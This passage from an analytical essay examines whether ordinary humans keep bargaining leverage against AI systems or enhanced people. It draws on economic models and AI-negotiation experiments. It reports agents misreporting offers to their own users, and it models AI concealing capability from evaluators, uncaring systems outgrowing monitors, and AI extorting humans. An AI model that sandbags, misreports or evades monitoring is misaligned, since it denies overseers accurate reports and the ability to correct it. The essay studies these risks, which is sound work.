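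Mohseni's model lets the AI's independence rise until humans add nothing, whereas Thompson's calculations assume that output falls when humans stop working. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote, arguing that a superintelligence might have better things to do than mine zinc, such as interstellar engineering. He treats a self-sufficient AI separately. He says it would have little reason to steal but might cause pollution, and humans might be able to bribe it to stop. They would have to offer something it wanted, and they could offer their property only if the AI didn't simply take it.

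So Thompson is right that a much stronger party doesn't always rob a weaker one. But most of the protection he describes would disappear once machines could do human work more cheaply. Whether that would happen depends partly on comparative advantage, the idea behind his footnote.

### Work without a livable income

Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time on it, even if others are better at it. Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his blog Noahpinion, gives an example. In a one-hour doctor's appointment, an AI using a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value, and a human doctor can produce $200. But the AI could use the same computing power to produce $2,000 of value as an electrical engineer. It makes sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient, for a total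 of $2,200, even though the AI is five times as productive as a doctor.

Smith concludes that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, as long as something limits the amount of AI without limiting humans. Computing power might be such a limit. He thinks building more of it wouldn't remove the limit, because a richer society would find new uses for AI and AI's time would become more valuable.

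The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much people would earn. In Smith's example, the human doctor does a fifth as much as the AI in an hour. If an hour of the AI's computing costs $2,000, replacing an hour of her work would cost $400, so it is worth paying her up to the $200 that her work produces. If the computing costs $10, replacing her would cost $2, and nobody would pay her more than that. She would still have a comparative advantage and both sides would still gain from the trade, but she couldn't live on $2 an hour.

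The economist Restrepo (2025) generalizes this limit in *We Won't be Missed*. If AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing, wages can't stay above the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. He also explains that the AI wouldn't leave medicine to humans indefinitely, because an economy that kept expanding its engineering but not its number of doctors would become badly unbalanced. AI would eventually do every kind of work that growth requires, though humans could still do some of it too.

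In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than before AI, but they stop rising with the economy, and workers' share of all income falls towards zero. He gives estimates of up to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and 10^54 for all the computers that might exist in the long run. Eight billion brains would add less than 10^28, a negligible fraction of the total.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is more pessimistic, because it considers resources that investment can't increase, such as land. In its model, output depends on labour, capital and land, with weights that add up to 1. If land has a weight of 0.1, and AI increases labour and capital a thousandfold while land and technology stay the same, output rises about 500-fold but the hourly wage halves. The essay says better technology could more than make up for this, possibly for many years, but argues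 that technology can't improve for ever. It puts the chance of wages falling below what a person needs to survive at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

When only humans work, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers would die and labour would become scarce. AI systems could keep working at a wage that covered their electricity but not a person's food. They could also make food more expensive by competing with crops for land.

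Smith accepts this danger. He compares it to the Colorado River, where agricultural companies use most of the water and nearby households sometimes go short. In the imaginary country, the owners of data centres could legally outbid farmers for the reservoir. He therefore favours limits on the land and energy that data centres may use. But humans would need enough political power to enforce those limits, so comparative advantage would protect them only if they already had another kind of leverage.

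Employment figures might not give much warning. In a computed example from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), all fourteen human workers keep their jobs after AI firms enter the market, but their wages fall because the AI firms' added output lowers the price of what the humans produce.

Epoch AI points out that people could live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity even if their work was worth almost nothing. But someone would have to honour their shares and pay their benefits. If people had nothing to withhold, whether that happened would again depend on how much the stronger party cared about them.

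### Being left alone

A being that doesn't need humans may also have little reason to hurt them. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, suggests that as people become less important to the economy, AI systems could eliminate them more easily but would also gain less by doing so. He compares people in that position to hunter-gatherers today, whom most people never think about because they don't stand in anyone's way. If hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to fight them.

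Mohseni agrees that humans would keep their baseline if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them. In his model, this is the case where the harm humans suffer without a deal is zero. But the AI can harm humans without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy or materials. Hunter-gatherers lost most of their land to people who wanted to farm it.

So it matters again whether the AI's goals are satiable. An AI that needed only one desert full of solar panels could easily leave farmers alone. If it always had a use for more panels, it would eventually build on the farms too.

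Besides having enough to live on, people might want to be able to correct the AI when it makes a mistake. This makes them an obstacle again, because correction may interfere with the AI's goals. Mohseni shows that an AI with all the bargaining power would then have to care about humans to some degree to tolerate their oversight, even if its goals were satiable. The more effective the oversight, the more the AI would have to care. Suppose humans put equal weight on control and consumption, and the AI's goal is fully met unless they correct it. The AI's level of care would have to be at least 0.5 if full control gave humans a 50% chance of correcting it, and at least about 0.67 if they were certain to correct it.

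A commenter on Barnett's essay argued that even though both sides usually do better by settling than by fighting, the settlement may be extortion. If AI systems could destroy humans with little loss to themselves, they might demand nearly everything in return for sparing them, and later demand the rest. Humans would be right to accept each time, since refusing would be worse. Nash's rule gives much the same result when, without a deal, the weaker side would be left with almost nothing and the stronger side could get nearly everything.

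Barnett replies that such extortion would probably still leave humans better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much new wealth. He thinks a comfortable retirement is realistic for humans even if they don't get everything they want. The reservoir example shows why new wealth doesn't guarantee this. Even if the enhanced doubled the supply to 200 units, the farmers would get only 22.5 if the enhanced could take 160 without their cooperation and leave them with 5. The outcome Barnett expects requires the AI to let people keep a decent share of the gains, and an AI that cared nothing for them would do that only under pressure.

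### If the stronger party is human

Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the stronger party in his model is whoever controls it, and "care" means how much they care about everyone else. The same equations could describe enhanced humans, but nobody has estimated the numbers for that case, so the comparison that follows is inference.

Family ties would lead the first enhanced people to care somewhat about ordinary humans, but unevenly. If each of the hundred thousand enhanced people in the imaginary country were close to 20 ordinary adults, those ties would cover at most two million people. The other 7.9 million would have to rely on the goodwill of strangers, or on knowing someone who knew an enhanced person.

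Shared needs would both strengthen and weaken ordinary humans' bargaining position. Enhanced people with biological bodies would need food, clean air and protection from disease, so they couldn't let the environment become unlivable. A strike by farm workers would affect them directly, but not an AI, which doesn't need food. But enhanced people would also want the same fertile valleys and fresh water as everyone else, while an AI might be able to operate just as well in a desert.

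Enhanced people's wants might also be easier to satisfy. One person can eat only so much, and most people with a good house and a secure income don't devote themselves to acquiring a thousand more houses. Some do keep accumulating, though, and enhanced people who ran large parts of their minds on computers might always want more computers.

A smaller gap in ability would probably help ordinary humans most. An enhanced surgeon who worked ten times as fast as anyone else would still have only 24 hours in a day, so she would gain by hiring someone to keep her accounts even if she could do them better herself. Enhanced children would also need time to grow up, so employers couldn't quickly replace ordinary workers with enhanced ones. Comparative advantage applies best to this situation, which wouldn't hold for brain emulations because their owners could copy them.

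But enhanced people would have machines too. If AI could keep the surgeon's accounts for a few cents, she would have no reason to hire anyone, however modest her enhancement. AI is developing much faster than human enhancement, so the first radically enhanced adults may never need ordinary workers. Ordinary humans would then have little to offer them in exchange, even if the two groups were still very similar, because machines would do the work.

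## Experiments in which unequal parties bargain

Researchers cannot yet observe an enhanced person bargaining with an ordinary one. The closest substitute is to have AI systems of different strength bargain for similar people, so that differences in the terms come from the negotiators. The results apply to enhanced people only if being enhanced is like having a better negotiator.

### Project Deal

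The most realistic of these experiments is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). The AI company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. In December 2025, its AI model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. For a week, the agents then advertised and haggled over snowboards, books and other belongings on the office messaging system. The employees couldn't step in or approve a deal.

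Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in the goods and exchanged them. Participants didn't learn which market was real until they had completed a survey.

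People in the mixed markets were randomly assigned Opus or Haiku, so the two models can be compared fairly. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12, so each gap was about a fifth of a typical price. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The average price gaps may be a little too high, because Opus may also have been better at finding promising deals.

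Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. So a person with the weaker model apparently couldn't offset the disadvantage by telling it to be tough.

### Losses that people don't notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each market, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. If preferences were random, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

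The ranking is weak evidence that people couldn't tell the difference. Even if 70% of such people preferred the results with Opus, a sample of 28 would fail to show it about half the time. The fairness ratings are more convincing. These participants also had an unusually good chance to notice a loss, because they could compare the results of all four markets, while someone selling a bicycle normally sees only one price.

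Unnoticed losses matter because people can't contest terms they don't know are bad. Suppose the farmers in the imaginary country use AI agents to buy water from the enhanced. If a farmer's canal runs dry, she will complain to her neighbours and may join a strike. But if she pays $120 for water that a better agent would have bought for $100, she has a signed contract and a full canal, and nothing seems wrong. Comparing prices with her neighbours won't help if they all use the same weak agent. The farmers might have enough votes to change the rules, but they would see no reason to do so.

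Closer supervision of an AI agent can improve the terms it negotiates. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with an AI model playing the user. When this user answered the agent's questions and had to approve the deal, the agent's side got 13.7% more on average than when the agent had only written instructions. There was no gain when the user kept telling the agent to decide.

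But in 14.3% of the games, agents misbehaved towards their own users. For example, some misreported the other side's offer or falsely claimed to have sent a counteroffer. The users couldn't see the agents' messages to each other, so they had to rely on their own agents' reports, as the water official relies on her machine's descriptions of the plans she approves.

### Losses in consumer markets

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents negotiate simulated sales of real cars, electronic devices and houses. Both agents had the list price. The buyer's agent also had a budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong negotiator and three smaller or older models as weak ones.

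Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than the price two strong agents agreed on for the same goods, and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less. If two strong agents would have agreed on $20,000 for a car that cost the dealer $16,000, a price 14% lower would cut the dealer's margin from $4,000 to $1,200.

The list price probably explains why weak buyers lost so much less. Two strong agents settled only about 6% below it, so a buyer who got no discount would not have lost much. A weak seller had no similar protection and could sell at cost or below. Ordinary humans might likewise lose less to a cleverer negotiator if something other than their own skill limited how bad the terms could get, such as a legal maximum price for water.

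Some buyers' agents even paid more than the list price after revealing a large budget when the seller asked. Weak agents were also worse at following instructions. Qwen2.5-7B accepted prices above its user's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with about 2% for DeepSeek-R1, and this was a bigger problem for users with low budgets. All these models are now old, but the gaps between them matter more here than how good any one of them was.

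### When the stronger side doesn't win

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer was told whether demand for its product would be high or low. In matches between two OpenAI models, the stronger one did better in both roles. GPT-5.2 got 52% of the gains when it bought from GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini got 35% when it bought from GPT-5.2.

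When the two sides used models from different companies, a model's rank poorly predicted how well it bargained. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is a top-tier model, yet as a seller it kept only 27% of the gains against the top models from Google and OpenAI. It tended to respond passively, with counteroffers that just added a margin to its costs, whereas Google's Gemini 3 Pro demanded most of the gains in its first offer.

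Liang and Xu also report that a more capable buyer doesn't necessarily win more for its owner. When the product sold at a higher retail price, GPT-4o-mini got 67% of the gains as a buyer and GPT-5.2 got only 41%. But each model was bargaining with a copy of itself, so a large share for GPT-4o-mini as a buyer meant a small share for it as a seller. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a strong agent meets a weak one. Weak models also made worse mistakes. In the main experiment, 19% of the deals made by the lowest tier of models left one side with an expected loss, while the top tier made no such deals.

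Patience mattered more than ability. The researchers told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting, using discount factors like the one in Thompson's model. A patient buyer facing an impatient seller got 71% of the gains, and an impatient buyer facing a patient seller got 40%. Standard bargaining theory predicts about 91% and 13%. So the agents took advantage of the other side's impatience, but much less than selfish and perfectly rational bargainers would have.

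Better information didn't reliably help either. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) gave one agent more information than the other but used the same model for both, so the experiment doesn't test differences in ability. The agents traded groceries such as rice and soap. Suppose a seller could get $1 for a bag of rice elsewhere and a buyer would have to pay $2 elsewhere, which leaves them $1 of gain to divide. In theory, a side that alone knows both prices should take most of that dollar. But in all five models tested, the less informed side did better, getting 58% to 70% of the gain on average.

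The likely reason is that the less informed agents asked for more. In about two-thirds of trials, they opened with an offer beyond the other side's real limit, because they didn't know where it was. The informed agents knew a deal was possible and conceded more to get it, so they failed to use their knowledge to get a better price. This wasn't out of generosity, since they often made misleading claims about their own limits.

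In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), small OpenAI models made a similar mistake when bargaining over a house. The buyer would pay up to $235,000, and the seller would accept as little as $225,000. When given details of the house and the local market, copies of GPT-4.1-nano typically settled at $235,000, whether the instructions gave the seller good alternatives and plenty of time or poor alternatives and a deadline. Among the four models tested, the more capable ones didn't bargain more effectively.

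These results suggest that general ability is different from skill at bargaining, and that many AI systems don't exploit their advantages. Training them to be agreeable may partly explain this, though Liang and Xu point out that it can't explain why some companies' models favour buyers and others favour sellers.

Such restraint may not last. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its profit, it drove harder bargains and became less honest. One version, trained as a seller, charged more on average than the goods were worth to the buyer. A weaker party that does well only because its opponent bargains badly can't count on doing well against an enhanced person or an AI system that has learned to bargain in its own interest.

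### When the stronger side can take or walk away

An employee in Project Deal whose agent failed to sell her bicycle still had the bicycle, so her disagreement point in Nash's rule was as good as her position before the market opened. Nobody could take her things or stop her from leaving, and the sums were small. The experiment therefore measured how two sides share a gain when both are free to refuse. The farmers could lose much more if the enhanced could empty the reservoir without the farmers' consent.

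*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) simulates a shared resource that one party can seize. Four AI agents draw money from a pool of $120. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to $120. In the equal version, each agent can take up to $30 a round. In another, one agent is a "king" who moves last and may take everything that remains.

Under equal rules, five of the six models that Borah compares in detail kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run. With a king, only GPT-4o did so, and GPT-5 went from preserving the pool in every run to preserving it in none.

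Looting wasn't profitable. Agents earned points for what they took and for what remained in the pool. If everyone left the pool alone, each agent would earn 30 points a round. A king who seized the full $120 would earn 40 points once and nothing afterwards. Thompson expects a patient ruler in this situation to tax people instead of robbing them, but most of these models didn't show that patience. In the runs where the pool lasted, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the final round, when they had no future income to protect.

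These models are from 2025 or earlier, and the king's power came from the rules, not from greater intelligence. A more capable king might hold back because it benefits from doing so, but this would protect the others only while the king gained more from a shared pool than from taking it all.

A stronger party might also decline to deal. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two AI players cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the right colour for each move. On some boards, Red can reach the goal alone, but Blue needs at least one of Red's chips. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. Red loses only 5 points by giving away one chip, and Blue can gain 75 from it. Blue could offer two of its own chips in return, which would leave both players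 better off.

Even so, the models performed poorly on these unequal boards, perhaps because they traded clumsily rather than because Red was indifferent to Blue. Negotiating contracts in advance could improve the results, but the game enforced those contracts. Ordinary humans would also need someone to enforce their contracts, and perhaps only the enhanced would have the power to do it.

The stronger agent in Project Deal also worked for a person, who was chosen at random. Outside an experiment, the same people might have the better agent every time. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) point out that wealthy users could pay for better agents and run more of them at once. They also think that cheap, capable agents could reduce inequality by doing work that used to require expensive experts.

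*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two proposals for narrowing the gap, which are to provide everyone with a basic service and to certify agents so that they deal only with others of similar ability. Either might help farmers bargain with enhanced people if the farmers could get agents about as good as those the enhanced people used. The proposals would help less if the stronger party were an AI system. The farmers' best negotiator would then be another AI, possibly a copy of the one it was bargaining against, and the farmers would have to trust it to take their side.

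## Whether leverage held today can be made to last

No radically enhanced person exists yet, and ordinary humans now hold nearly all the leverage. They run the power stations, train the AI systems and decide which embryo edits are legal. They could use this position to demand good terms from whoever later becomes more powerful than them, but the other side would have to keep those terms once it was strong enough to break them.

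### Why a rising power's promises are hard to believe

Political scientists met this problem when they tried to explain wars. Fighting destroys things, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to a war. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one reason states don't always reach a settlement is that they can't trust each other to keep it. A state that is growing stronger can promise to respect its neighbour's border, but in ten years it will be able to demand more at little risk, and both know it. The neighbour may therefore attack now, while it still has a chance. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) develops this idea and traces the danger to large, rapid shifts in power.

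The farmers could face the same problem over the reservoir. They get 45 units of water a year and the enhanced get 55. Suppose the enhanced have not yet dug their new channel, which would also stop leaks and raise the supply from 100 units to 120. The farmers can still block the work. The enhanced offer them 50 units a year forever to allow it, which would leave 70 for the enhanced.

Both sides would gain from this deal. But once the channel is open, the enhanced will be able to take 100 units on their own and leave the farmers with 5. If the enhanced then insist on renegotiating, Nash's rule will give the farmers only 12.5. The farmers foresee this, so they block the channel and keep their 45 units. Compared with the deal, they lose 5 units a year and the enhanced lose 15. The farmers would block the channel even if that ended all cooperation and left them with only the 30 units from their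 old canals.

Even if the enhanced intend to keep the offer when they make it, different people may be in charge in 30 years, or the same people may have different values.

Mohseni adds a second period to his model of humans and AI. After the first agreement, humans can either let AI develop further or halt its development and keep their current terms. They halt if they expect the next agreement to be worse for them. If the AI could commit in advance to a later share, humans would halt only when no later share could make one side better off without hurting the other.

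Enough care for humans would also remove the need to halt, but a moderate amount can make wasteful halts more common. In Mohseni's worked example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100, and he varies how independent it becomes and how much bargaining power it gains. If the AI doesn't care about humans at all, humans halt wastefully in 65% of the cases he computes. The figure rises to 86% with care of 0.8, then falls to 43% at 0.99 and zero at 0.998. It rises at first because an AI with care of 0.8 gives humans everything while it is weak, so they have more to lose when it grows strong. These percentages describe the cases Mohseni chose, so they are not forecasts.

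Humans also have to know when to stop an AI. If they would stop any highly capable AI, then every highly capable AI has a reason to seem less capable, including one that cares about humans but wants to carry on. Suppose carrying on is worth 100 to the AI and evaluators would catch 40% of attempts to hide capability. Hiding is then worthwhile if its drawbacks for the AI add up to less than 60. In Mohseni's model, good and bad systems both hide, provided that highly capable systems are rare enough for humans to trust a low score. Humans then learn little from a low score, and catching an AI hiding its capability doesn't show that it has bad values. Mohseni therefore advises against stopping an AI only because it is highly capable. An enhanced teenager could likewise fail an intelligence test on purpose if the law restricted everyone above a certain score.

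Mohseni concludes that binding terms are best made while humans still have leverage. Humans would have to bargain for any device that commits the AI, so they will get a worse one if they wait. The device must also keep binding an AI that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it. The farmers would therefore be wise to ask for more than a signature. They could insist on a gate in the channel that only they can open, though this would help only until the enhanced beings could dig around it.

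### What AI still needs from people

How long humans have to make such terms depends on how quickly AI stops relying on people. Mohseni suggests tracking this reliance as well as AI's capabilities. AI companies have published some figures on this, mostly about their own research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, and that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

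Google has given differing accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own development. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in a late November interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. By this he meant AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. These accounts could both be true if AI now does much of the work but the remaining problems have become harder.

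So AI research still needs people, though less than it did in the spring. If the odds of OpenAI's agents completing these tasks kept rising as they did between March and October, the agents would complete about 71% of them by May 2027 and 87% by December 2027. The trend may not continue, and even if it did, somebody would still have to choose the tasks.

Mohseni defines independence as the fraction of its output that an AI could produce without people, and none of these figures measures that. If everyone stopped work tomorrow, power stations would start to fail and data centres would go down with them, however good the agents were at research. To do without people completely, machines would have to mine metals, make chips and repair the grid. The need for people to do this physical work will probably outlast the need for human researchers, although AI that is good at research could end it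 sooner by designing better robots.

### Who holds the leverage

Even if AI depends on human work, the people who do the work may gain nothing from it. Suppose an AI company needs a crew to maintain a power station, and two towns could each supply one. The work is worth 50 units to the company, and either town would have 10 units without the contract. If there were only one town, it could hold out for much more than 10. With two, the company still needs a crew but can hire from either town, so the towns undercut each other until the winner gets 10, no more than it would have had without the contract.

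Mohseni proves that this holds for any number of identical groups above one. Leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, which he calls a chokepoint. The two towns could create one by forming a union. But a union of all the world's electricians would have to include countries competing to attract data centres.

This matters for proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. These people remain better off than before AI until its independence passes 0.92, even if it doesn't care about them. For everyone else to be better off, the AI's care must be 0.81 when its independence is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and more to lose, which is plausible because most people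 are easier to replace than the owner of a chip factory. In the imaginary country, the owners might well be the hundred thousand enhanced people.

Most people have never controlled a chokepoint, yet many live under governments that treat them fairly well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues, much as Harari does, that this is partly because economies and states have needed them. People influence these institutions openly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them just by being necessary, which is easy to overlook because every economy so far has needed people.

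In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers receive about 60% of national income. A shop sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because an employer needs their work. If AI did the work instead, less money would reach those customers, and businesses would increasingly produce for other buyers. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

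Each of these changes would make the others harder to reverse. People might vote to protect their jobs, but the companies that had replaced them would have more money to spend on influencing the vote. No AI system would have to rebel or plan any of this. People might not notice for a long time, because they could be getting richer from shares or government payments while their influence shrank. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this.

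Countries that depend on oil revenue offer some evidence. Mohseni cites research by Michael Ross finding that states which depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. Norway is an encouraging exception. It was a stable democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them if they are strong enough beforehand. But Norway still needs its citizens as nurses, soldiers and oil workers, so its example doesn't show what would happen in a state that didn't need its citizens at all.

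### Law and its enforcers

Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that law matters more than shared values. As Mohseni summarises the argument, humans could live like pensioners on income from what they own, provided everyone accepted the same law.

AI systems might respect human property for selfish reasons. They would need contracts and courts to deal with each other, and a court that took away humans' property might take theirs next. But courts can protect one group's property and not another's. In the American South before the Civil War, planters could enforce contracts against each other and had no reason to fear losing their own property rights, even though the people they enslaved could own nothing.

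The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property. An AI with these rights could gain from repeated trade with humans, and it would lose those gains if it attacked them. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Their proposal is therefore strongest while human work is still worth buying. Mohseni points out that as the AI stops depending on humans, the gains from trade shrink to nothing, and so does its reason to respect the contracts.

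Barnett expects AI systems to pursue their goals through legal rights, jobs and trade, and he compares them to genetically engineered humans. Such people might become smarter than everyone else and better at persuasion and deceit, but that would not mean they would overthrow the government. He thinks they would mostly work within existing institutions.

That seems right for the first enhanced generation, who would grow up under those institutions and have relatives they wanted the law to protect. But it is only partly reassuring, because the hundred thousand in the imaginary country gain control without breaking the law, and Wikler's enhanced majority uses the law to take away other people's rights. AI systems would also have no such relatives.

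All these proposals need something to enforce the law once humans no longer can. Mohseni says the enforcer would have to be either another AI, whose care for humans would then matter, or a constraint inside the AI, which amounts to giving it the right values. Enhanced people raise the same difficulty. If only enhanced detectives could catch enhanced criminals, the farmers would depend on what the detectives cared about.

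Law can still make good enforcers more effective. A detective who thinks the farmers are being cheated may do nothing if she expects her colleagues to ignore it. If there is a clear rule that everyone knows, such as a constitutional ban on taking water without payment, all the detectives know when to act, and each can expect support from the others. This works only while enough detectives want to enforce the rule.

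### When caring is a disadvantage

Enforcers who start out caring about humans might be outcompeted by others who don't. Mohseni models this for a population of two kinds of AI systems. Suppose the caring kind leaves humans 20% of its resources, the uncaring kind leaves them nothing, and each grows in proportion to what it keeps. The caring systems then keep 80%, while the uncaring ones keep everything except what they lose in penalties.

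The expected penalty is the chance that monitors catch an uncaring system multiplied by the fraction of its resources they then take. If the penalty is below 0.2, the uncaring kind spreads. Monitors who take half the resources of every system they catch must catch more than 40% of them. If they catch 20%, the expected penalty is 0.1, so the uncaring systems keep 0.9 of their resources on average. Starting from one system in a thousand, they would make up half the population after about 69 of the model's time periods.

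Keeping uncaring systems in check is harder if the monitors are AI systems too. Suppose only caring systems report uncaring ones, and they catch 80% of them at first. The expected penalty starts at 0.4 but falls as the share of caring systems falls. If uncaring systems ever make up more than half the population, the penalty drops below 0.2 and they take over. If the monitors catch only 50% at first, uncaring systems take over once they exceed a fifth of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

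A few very generous AI systems would not solve the problem. In an extension of the model, every system that cares about humans benefits when another supports them, so each would rather leave the support to others. The most caring systems give the most, so they grow the slowest. If even one system with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls until humans are no better off than before AI, or are worse off.

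The model assumes that whatever keeps more resources spreads faster, but developers and customers can prevent this. A developer who retires an uncaring AI system imposes a penalty in Mohseni's sense, and so does a customer who stops using it. This selection resembles dog breeding more than natural selection. The danger is that customers would choose systems for how well they served the customer, regardless of what they left for anyone else.

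Enhanced people with ordinary bodies would probably be less exposed to this pressure, since someone who keeps twice as much money doesn't have twice as many children. Their companies would be more exposed, because an enhanced owner who sells farmers cheap water will have less money to buy the next reservoir than one who doesn't.

### Many grades of ability

The discussion so far has mostly put enhanced beings on one side and ordinary humans on the other. The lawyer George Annas and two colleagues did the same in a famous warning, *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002). They feared that posthumans would see ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary people, in the most violent form of the commitment problem, might try to kill the posthumans first.

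Bostrom replied in *In Defence of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that people would probably have many different enhancements, and the least enhanced would overlap with the most gifted of the unenhanced, so there would not be two distinct camps. He pointed out that the tallest 90% of people could already unite and enslave the shortest 10%, but they don't. Modern societies contain many groups that could overpower the rest, and their laws and institutions work even though people are not equally able.

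Height is an easy case, because tall people have no common interests and don't become more powerful every year. But Bostrom is right that overlap matters, since people in the middle may have a selfish reason to defend those at the bottom. Suppose a country has three groups with strengths of 3, 4 and 5. The two stronger groups could easily rob the weakest, but the middle group would then face the strongest alone and would probably be robbed next. It is safer if it protects the weakest group and keeps an ally.

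If the strongest group grows from 5 to 8, this reasoning fails, because the other two total only 7. So a mixed society protects its weakest members as long as no single group can defeat all the others combined. Genetic enhancement might preserve such a balance for some time, since every child would be a little different. Brain implants might not, if a hundred thousand people with very different natural abilities all relied on the same AI system for advice.

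AI systems also vary in capability, and humans could try to play them off against each other. But Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or models run by one developer, may bargain as a single party. Even if AI systems did compete, humans could get no more than their cooperation was worth to those systems, and that value would shrink as the systems needed humans less.

### Enhancement for everyone

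Another way to protect ordinary humans would be to offer enhancement to all of them, so that few remained in the weaker group. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, explains why a single offer wouldn't be enough. He supposes that enhancements improve as fast as phones and cameras, so the best one available looks clunky within five years and embarrassing within ten. Each cohort of enhanced people would then fall behind the next while still in its twenties.

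Many enhancements would be hard to update. Parents can choose or edit an embryo only once. Implants may have to go in during early childhood, as cochlear implants often do, because a young brain learns to use them more easily. Surgery on adults leaves scar tissue that can rule out a better implant later. Someone with an obsolete enhancement might be worse off than someone with none. Sparrow imagines a person who never learned to read because an implant connected them to the internet. The implant then stops working because its manufacturer has closed.

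A government that wanted to keep everyone equal would have to renew the whole population's enhancements every few years. If an upgrade cost $40,000 and lasted five years, upgrading the imaginary country's ten million adults would cost $80 billion a year. The government would also have to decide what to do about people who refused and, if the only good methods worked on embryos, about people who were already adults.

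Sparrow admits that his argument depends on the pace of improvement. If important improvements took decades, people could accept being overtaken gradually, as they do now. Current genetic methods are advancing more slowly than he supposes, and children take 20 years to grow up. His argument applies best to people whose abilities come from a connected AI system, though they might be able to update the software.

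He suggests that societies might ban enhancements that can't be updated. If such an enhancement is on sale, each person has a reason to buy it to avoid falling behind, even though everyone might prefer that nobody could buy it. He thinks governments could enforce a ban by withholding research money and regulating the surgeons and pharmacists who would provide the enhancements. Ordinary humans would then be using their leverage while they still had it. But they would also give up the health and longer lives that some of these enhancements could bring, and the ban would do nothing about AI, which doesn't depend on surgeons.

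### Whether each cohort would protect the last

If enhancement continued in cohorts, almost everyone would eventually belong to a weaker group. Sparrow doubts that the newest cohort would look after those it had overtaken. He notes that wealthy Californians live about twice as long as poor people in sub-Saharan Africa, and that too few Californians care enough to do much about it.

A more hopeful argument, which Sparrow doesn't make, is that enhanced people would have reason to protect the weak because stronger cohorts would later surpass them. Suppose an engineer is enhanced at 20 and lives to 200, and a stronger cohort arrives every five years. She would be among the strongest for five years, and 35 stronger cohorts would arrive over the remaining 175. A custom that the strong leave the weak a decent share would require her to give something up for five years, but would protect her for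 the rest of her life. Pensions work in a similar way, since workers support the retired and expect younger workers to support them in turn.

Suppose her cohort would lose 10 units by following the custom and gain 50 by being protected later. Following it would be in the cohort's interest if there were more than a 20% chance that stronger successors would come and would treat the cohort as it had treated others. Even if successors were certain to come, the chance could be below 20%, because they might not care how an earlier cohort had behaved.

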